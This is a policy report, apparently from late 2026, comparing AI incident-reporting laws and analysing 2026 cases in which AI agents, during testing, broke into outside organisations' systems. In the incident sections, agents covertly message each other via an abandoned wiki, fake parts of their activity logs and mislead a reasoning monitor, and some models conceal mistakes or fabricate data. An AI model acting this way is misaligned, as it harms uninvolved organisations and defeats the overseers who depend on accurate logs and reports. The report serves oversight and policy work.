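The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under New York's act, smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no penalty if they don't. Chip Dispatch mistakenly describes the act as covering only companies above the revenue threshold.

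A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In the previous section's example, where disclosure cost a firm $20 million, a fine of that size made reporting worthwhile only if the firm had more than a 95 percent chance of being exposed.

The penalty for failing to follow a safety framework may do more to make companies look for incidents. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it identifies critical safety incidents. If a company promised to check its agents' logs every week and then didn't, California's attorney general could seek a fine. The threat of a fine partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection that companies have a reason to assess less, but each company writes its own framework and can keep its promises vague.

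From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The auditor must have access to whatever materials are reasonably necessary. The audit requirement covers the part of the act on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. Auditors would therefore check whether a company followed its own procedure for finding incidents, but they would not have to count the ones it missed.

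New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its office opened a registration portal in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027 or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state attorney general also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Information from employees and the public

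All three states let anyone report a critical safety incident. California's portal is already open to the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. Few outsiders could recognise a critical safety incident, because the evidence is usually in the company's records.

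SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send the person who made a disclosure monthly updates on its investigation. The updates would avoid a common drawback of anonymous reporting, which is that people don't learn what happened to their reports.

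These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections apply to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the portal. Even a covered employee who reported through the portal might therefore need the general law.

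Illinois has similar protections and includes its emergency agency among the recipients. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law.

Even when there has been no incident, large developers must send each state a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, when outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem. In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the state, but in New York and Illinois, officials must agree to the change.

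The public will learn much less. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. The reports must contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents. If California has received one or two reports, officials could hardly describe them without revealing the company involved, so the first annual report may give little more than a count.

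### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A single death or serious injury is enough, even if nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it. Serious property damage can count even if it is far below $1 billion.

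The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. After becoming aware of an incident, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline also applies to theft of a model's weights, which California's law requires companies to report only if the theft injured somebody.

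The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the rules, and the Act offers no immunity for reporting. The office also runs a whistleblower channel.

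Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

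### Federal demands, guidance and bills

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer mentions no statute or penalty behind the demand. For now, compliance seems to depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

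The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents, according to Hoefer. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the controls its operator put in place to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks a control incident occurred when an Anthropic model filed real visa applications while it was supposed to be practising on a copy of the form.

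The definition of a control incident is much wider than the state laws' definitions because it doesn't require injury, catastrophic risk or deception. But it excludes some events the states might include, in which an agent acts mainly because an outsider manipulated it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They provide channels for companies to share information about both kinds of event. Companies are supposed to preserve the evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

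Following the guidance would produce far more useful reports than California's short form, but companies can ignore it. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. For a similar reason, Reynard argued that a reporting system needs use immunity to succeed.

A draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to report incidents under rules similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to LawAI. It would also expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now within NIST, and put it in charge of the reporting rules and a system of independent audits. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the state rules into federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

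The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including all three described here. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, warned that the bill did not tie this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override could survive, and companies would have no state or federal reporting rules. The state laws already let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

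### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's office released recommendations for strengthening SB 53. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for the state to "expand safety incident reporting" but gives no new threshold or deadline. The state would also set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and have the power to limit AI systems' development of their own successors.

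The recommendations would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. This could reduce the harm from incidents officials know about, but it would also give companies another reason not to report them, because a report might lead to a shutdown. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

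### The rules compared

The table covers rules already adopted, including those that take effect in January 2027. It lists the state laws as partly covering near misses because their deception category does not require that anyone was hurt.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, 15 days | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 72 hours | Yes, 2 to 15 days under the Code | No |
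| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Immunity | None | None | None | None | Unclear |
| Confidentiality | From the public; enforcer may see reports | From the public; enforcer may see reports | From the public; enforcer receives every report | From the public; enforcer receives every report | Unclear |
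| Near misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Who else may report | Anyone; safety staff have special protection | Anyone; no special protection for staff | Anyone; safety staff have special protection | Whistleblowers | Unclear |

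## AI incidents in 2026: what was reported and how it was found

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing. These disclosures show who noticed the incidents, how long that took, and which incidents the new laws don't cover. A California official described the disclosures as voluntary, so they aren't evidence of whether a legal duty to report works.

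### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about eight weeks before the company understood them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that AI agents in testing were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages. They fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and investigators connected the agents to the break-in the next day.

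Hugging Face was faster. It detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had told it whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the attack when the two security teams got in touch.

Somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem in May, so the failure came at the next step, when staff had to recognise what they were seeing and tell the right people. Immunity for reporters would probably not have helped, because nothing suggests that fear kept the team quiet. But this account comes from OpenAI itself. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that examined the agents' behaviour, agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, so we cannot tell from their report why the warning in May went no further.

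OpenAI's first disclosure was also incomplete. A week later the company added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and that models had got into a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners as its review continued.

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission on their incidents before publishing, according to Foo (2026). It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required this. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Act's reporting duty begins once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, also copied some of Hugging Face's private data. The companies would not yet have risked a fine by staying silent,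 because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August.

### California's answer

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told members that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number.

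Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Legislators can find out little about this because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027, so the remark is not evidence that a company broke the law.

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That aim is reasonable, because an office that received reports of every phishing email and stolen password would soon stop reading them, but it is a weak answer here because this incident was not a routine breach. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the world, and Snow had told the hearing that the summer's cases were the first publicly confirmed ones in which frontier models, acting on their own, had compromised the working systems of uninvolved businesses.

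The incident may also have been closer to the threshold than the hearing suggested. Bauer-Kahan and Snow discussed the threshold mainly as 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, but SB 53 also covers a loss of control that injures one person and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in apparently injured nobody, so the deception provision is the one that might apply. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

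KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking skill. Snow also did not discuss the remaining question of whether the faked logs showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's reading may still be right, but not obviously so.

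At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes", and thought the companies' voluntary statements were probably more useful to the state than anything the law would produce. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, suggested reconsidering the amount of training that brings a model under the law. Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds. Seven months after the law took effect, the office was also still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report.

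State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the break-in, so the state may learn more from that investigation than from its reporting system.

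### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic searched the transcripts of its model tests, which record what the models wrote and did. This is the closest thing AI has to case-note review.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and halted its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in which models had entered the systems of three organisations. On 27 July it notified the organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and on 30 July it published its findings.

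The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, but the search that found it took about a day. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026).

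Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected the activity. Hugging Face did notice its intruders, but it is a technology company with a security team, and it faced more than 17,000 automated actions. A smaller organisation facing a single model may not notice an intrusion. Regulators therefore cannot count on victims to report incidents that a developer misses or does not disclose.

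#### The transcripts it missed

In August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed while it was collecting material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The model had also had internet access in these runs. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Nobody interrupted the model, and it stopped only when it had used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

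Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The mistake was therefore in selecting which transcripts to read, which left some out of the review.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The method resembled a trigger tool. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent). Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

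This is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not hold dozens more break-ins of the same kind, but it is weaker than it looks in three respects:

- Finding the four known incidents again is an easy test, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.
- The reviewer was an AI model. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. The reviewer in the large search did flag that incident, but a subtler one might have misled it.
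- Anthropic reported only on incidents "of similar or worse severity". It did not say how many lesser ones the search turned up, and in hospitals the minor events are the most numerous.

The company was also reviewing itself, while the US inspector general used physicians who did not work for the hospitals. METR's investigation should be a stronger check. Anthropic agreed to give it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. These terms are much broader than the 18-day window OpenAI allowed.

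#### A first account that changed

In July Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matched what their developer intended). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought they had believed it. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had ignored good evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

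If the state laws had covered these incidents, Anthropic would have had to report them by 27 July in states with a 72-hour deadline and by 8 August in California, counting from 24 July, when it identified them. The revised account did not appear until 9 September, so a report filed on time would have given officials the mistaken explanation, and California's law would not have required Anthropic to correct it. Early reports are useful for warning others, but a regulator that wants to know the cause needs to ask again later, as NASA's analysts do when they phone a pilot.

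### The later disclosures

The table lists the main incidents in the order the public learned of them. Most of these cases have no published legal ruling, so several entries in the last column are judgements based on the text of the laws.

| Incident | Public in 2026 | Who found it | Time to discovery | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 21 July | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its models | 9 days to trace it, 8 weeks from the first signs | California: no, according to the state. EU: unclear |
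| Anthropic: three break-ins | 30 July | Anthropic, by searching transcripts | Up to 3 months | California: no, according to the state. EU: unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute: test of an Anthropic model | 4 August | The institute | Unclear | Probably not |
| Meta: one break-in | 5 or 6 August | Unclear | Unclear | California: no, according to the state. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI: German wiki | 4 September | Outside researchers; OpenAI's leaders already knew | Unclear | California: no. EU: possibly |
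| Anthropic: fourth break-in | 9 September | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | 7 months | California: probably not. EU: unclear |
| OpenAI: six cases | 16 September | OpenAI | Unclear | Probably not |

Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's. Irregular had also been testing Meta's model, and its spokesperson called the fault the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A contractor that works for several developers may be the first to see that a fault affects all of them, but the state laws require developers, not contractors, to report incidents.

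Accounts differ on whether Meta disclosed its incident unprompted. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator's letter to Mark Zuckerberg, dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it. In July, about two weeks before the incident became public, KQED had listed Meta among the developers whose silence did not prove that they had no incidents.

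The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported its own incident on 4 August. A model it was testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It has no customers to lose by admitting a mistake, so its openness is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

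#### An incident OpenAI kept quiet about

The German wiki incident is the only one that a company clearly knew about and did not tell the public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned site for German software developers to message one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the evidence on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

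OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was similar to others it had already shared. Reuters reported that the company had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while facing criticism over Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Both accounts may be true. OpenAI's stated reason is the one indifferent doctors give for not reporting drug reactions. It is a poor one here, because disclosing a second case in a different place would have given other website owners reason to check their logs.

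The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI may have told the regulator soon after learning of the episode, while keeping it from the public, or only after the researchers published. TNW notes that nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline, if any, applied.

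TNW also writes that outsiders, not OpenAI, found the episode. This is hard to reconcile with the report that OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks earlier, unless they learned of it from someone else or only after the agents had stopped posting.

#### Reports under OpenAI's own rules

On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports, the first under a disclosure framework it had promised after the wiki episode. They described models that had tried to conceal mistakes, fabricated data or acted without permission during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework also covers unapproved coordination between AI systems and attempts to evade oversight, which makes it much broader than SB 53.

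Events like these would be reported to California only under the deception category, if at all. They may also fall outside the EU's rules because the models were unreleased, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. No law therefore seems to have required OpenAI to disclose them. OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, and outsiders cannot tell how many other cases it considered and left out.

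Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI is also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. This process may prove more useful than the six reports. If the team that saw the agents' messages in May had had a clear place to report them, the managers who opened the July investigation might have known about them before testing resumed.

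### Why the cases do not give a rate

Anthropic's searches are the closest thing to a reference count of AI incidents. By the measure used in the hospital studies, the company had captured none of its four break-ins before it searched for them. But four is a very small sample, and a monitoring system that caught half of all such incidents would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. All four also happened in tests that Irregular had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet, so they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

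The searches also don't show how often models do this. The first search found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. The larger search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from settings where a break-in was less likely. Neither rate applies to other companies, whose tests and models differ.

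There is also little evidence of concealment. OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki, but no American law required it to speak, and it did report to the Commission at some point. Anthropic seems to have been silent before 23 July because it was unaware of the problem. It says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual activity before that date, but Anthropic did not answer in its August reply. It also did not say how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year, or whether it had told any government body.

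Other developers' silence could mean that they had no incidents, that they have not searched, or that they searched and said nothing. Until 23 July, outsiders could not have told which of these was true of Anthropic. Comparing companies by their number of disclosed incidents would therefore penalise those that searched hardest. A company that has read none of its transcripts would look better than Anthropic, which has four break-ins on record after reading hundreds of millions.

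## What the older systems predict for AI developers

When researchers compared reports with an independent count, they usually found that people had reported fewer than half of the harmful events, and often fewer than a tenth. AI developers also decide for themselves what to report, so by analogy most of their incidents go unreported too. By the same reasoning, whatever raised reporting in hospitals and aviation should raise it among developers. Both predictions depend on how closely a developer resembles a doctor, hospital, drug company or pilot, and the resemblance is poor in several ways.

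### How AI developers differ

The AI laws cover only a small number of companies. If officials published the date of an incident, the kind of test and the kind of victim, rivals could probably work out which company was involved. A given report to NASA, by contrast, might have come from any of many thousands of pilots. AI companies therefore cannot expect anonymity, but an employee can if enough colleagues knew about the event. If only four engineers saw a log, removing the name from a report about it would not protect the person who wrote it.

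An AI developer is both the source of an incident and the main witness to it. Because it made the product, it is more like a drug manufacturer than a doctor reporting a reaction. But manufacturers depend on doctors to tell them about reactions, while a developer can see for itself what its models do during testing. It sees less once other people run the model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, point out that companies cannot easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

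Developers can search their records far more thoroughly than hospitals can, because software logs what a model does whether or not anybody thinks it is important. But models can tamper with these logs, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs. Matias and Zhang argue that training models by reward gives them an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to minimise the problem.

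A drug regulator that hears of 4 percent of cases of a severe skin reaction will still learn of the danger eventually, because patients keep taking the drug. AI developers may have only a few serious incidents a year. If they had five and reported each with a probability of 14 percent, the share of adverse events that American hospital staff reported in the 2012 study, there would be a 47 percent chance that officials heard of none (0.86⁵). If developers reported half, that chance would fall to 3 percent, but officials would still miss two or three incidents on average, and each might be the only one of its kind.

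Disclosure also carries commercial and security risks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and pesticides. Wei and Heim note that competition may discourage AI developers from reporting voluntarily, and that developers have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators may need. Details of a security weakness can also help an attacker, so officials cannot circulate every report freely.

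Lawsuits may become a bigger worry for AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). By October 2026, the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Either approach would give victims a better chance of compensation, but it would also give companies another reason not to report incidents.

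### Predictions for each design feature

The table rates the evidence for each prediction by how directly researchers have measured the effect and how closely the people they studied resemble AI developers.

| Feature | Prediction for AI developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty with a penalty | More reports of incidents that plainly meet the definition, few of any others | Fairly strong for duties on organisations; weak for the size of the fine |
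| Near-miss reporting | Many more reports and earlier warnings, but a heavy sorting job | Moderate |
| Required log searches | The largest gain in incidents found | Strong that searching works; none on a legal duty to search |
| Immunity | More candour from employees; little effect on companies unless it covers lawsuits | Moderate for individuals; weak for companies |
| Confidentiality | More reports from employees if they trust the recipient | Moderate for individuals; weak for companies |
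| More kinds of reporter | More incidents that affect outsiders come to light | Moderate |
| Feedback | Reporting lasts longer | Weak, mostly what reporters say |

#### A duty with a penalty

In the first year that the law required them to report, Canadian hospitals sent almost six times as many reports as before, although they faced almost no threat of punishment for not reporting. Drug manufacturers, which need a regulator's permission to sell, send most of the reports that regulators hold. Both results suggest that AI developers will usually report incidents they recognise as reportable, but neither shows how much fines would increase reporting.

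Data-breach laws are a closer parallel, because a company that loses its customers' data holds most of the evidence and may lose business by admitting it. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that compulsory reports to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Complaints are an indirect measure and don't show what share of breaches companies reported. But companies evidently used the exemption, and AI developers could similarly use a phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" to avoid reporting incidents.

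The European definition may already have contributed to one incident going unreported. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty to report was partly responsible.

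LawAI recommends that California list reportable events that a company can observe without estimating risk. A developer would report a theft of unreleased model weights, a model getting around its controls, or an autonomous cyberattack when it happened, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would also cover every model a frontier developer trains, because smaller models may soon match today's largest ones.

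The evidence favours this change over a larger fine. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. A company cannot be fined for failing to report something the law does not cover, however high the maximum fine.

A duty to report should also make reports arrive sooner. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and a fuller account later. An early notice may contain mistakes, but officials could correct them if they had the power to ask questions. The AI Office opened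 an investigation after judging OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient, but California's law gives officials no power to demand more information.

#### Near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The case for this is that investigators learned concrete lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials held that nobody had to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting compulsory only after a company has deployed a system, so it would probably miss most of the summer's break-ins.

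Near misses also help make up for the small number of serious events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If one serious incident followed 300 near misses of the same kind, and developers reported only 2 percent of those, officials would receive six warnings on average before the harm occurred. The ratio comes from older industries, and nobody knows whether it holds for AI. The warnings would help only if the near misses had the same causes as the serious incident and somebody noticed the pattern.

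That second condition is hard to meet in practice. If there are 300 near misses for each harmful event, reporting all of them in a year with ten harmful events would bring officials another 3,000 reports. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues treat how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. NASA handles far more reports than that through ASRS, which is encouraging, but it has trained analysts and decades of practice. California was still writing its procedures for serious reports in August.

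LawAI would ask developers to report near misses and anything else they considered material to public safety, health or national security. A company with a narrow view of what is material could leave out a lot. This matters less if developers must still report the listed observable events, because the company's judgement would only add to that list.

#### Required log searches

At three American hospitals, reviewers using a trigger tool found almost ninety times as many harmful events as staff had reported. Anthropic found three break-ins within about a day of starting to search its test records, one of which it had missed for about three months. Searching records has evidence of a larger effect than any other measure in the table, and it can find events that nobody noticed, which immunity and fines cannot do.

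Nobody has tested a law that makes organisations search for incidents. Canada's duty covers only reactions that hospitals have documented, and most of the mandates that researchers have studied have a similar limit. If a law punished unreported incidents severely without requiring a search, companies would have more reason not to look. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. GovAI would specify the data that developers must preserve, and LawAI would require them to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Preservation matters because discovery can be slow. For example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in after about seven months.

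A regulator would need to define a good search. The search has to look for warning signs, as a trigger tool does, and somebody independent has to check how much it misses. Reading a random sample of records would not be enough. Anthropic's large search covered 481 million transcripts and found four break-ins, so a random sample of one million would have had less than a 1 percent chance of containing any of them (4 ÷ 481).

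Outsiders could check the search by writing realistic records of break-ins and planting them among the real ones without telling the company's reviewers. This would be a harder test than finding four incidents the company already knew about. If the outsiders planted 30 records and the search found them all, a regulator could be fairly confident that it caught most incidents of those kinds, because a search that missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). The test would not show whether the search caught kinds of incident that the outsiders had not imagined.

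Searching a developer's logs also has limits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which surveys how organisations monitor AI systems, warns that large numbers of alerts burden the people who must check them and that logging users' activity raises privacy concerns. The privacy concerns are much weaker for training and testing logs, most of which contain no customer conversations, so a required search could reasonably start with those logs.

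#### Immunity

Reports of near midair collisions fell by 86 percent in 1972 after the FAA withdrew immunity, so protection matters to some people who fear punishment. That evidence concerns pilots and controllers, though, and the American record with companies is less encouraging. Companies that disclosed violations to the EPA mostly disclosed paperwork failures, and Southwest Airlines kept flying unsafe aircraft after reporting itself. A safe harbour for AI developers would probably bring in more reports, but with minor incidents overrepresented.

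How many more reports immunity brought in would depend on what it covered. In the earlier example, disclosure cost a company $20 million and exposure cost $21 million, so the company reported only if it saw more than a 95 percent chance of exposure. Suppose $1 million of the disclosure cost is a state fine for a broken safety promise that the report reveals, and $8 million comes from lawsuits that rely on the report. Waiving the fine lowers the required chance to 90 percent (19 ÷ 21). Keeping the report out of lawsuits as well lowers it to 52 percent (11 ÷ 21). These figures are invented, but American state fines are small enough that immunity from them alone would change few decisions. In the EU, where a fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, a regulator's promise of immunity is worth much more.

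GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which is sensible when the evidence is this thin. A trial could show whether protected companies reported more of their serious incidents or only more trivial ones, particularly if someone searched their logs before and after. LawAI describes a milder option for Europe, in which the AI Office would treat companies that reported all their incidents as acting in good faith and would concentrate on monitoring them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* adds a financial incentive to legal protection. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Companies that left out incidents could then lose money, but only if officials could discover the omissions.

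The White House has moved in the same direction, but it is unclear how far. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software company's news page, describes advice to federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, describes only a discussion about encouraging banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks, not an adopted rule. A federal law that protects some sharing of cyber-threat information is due to lapse on 11 December 2026.

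#### Confidentiality

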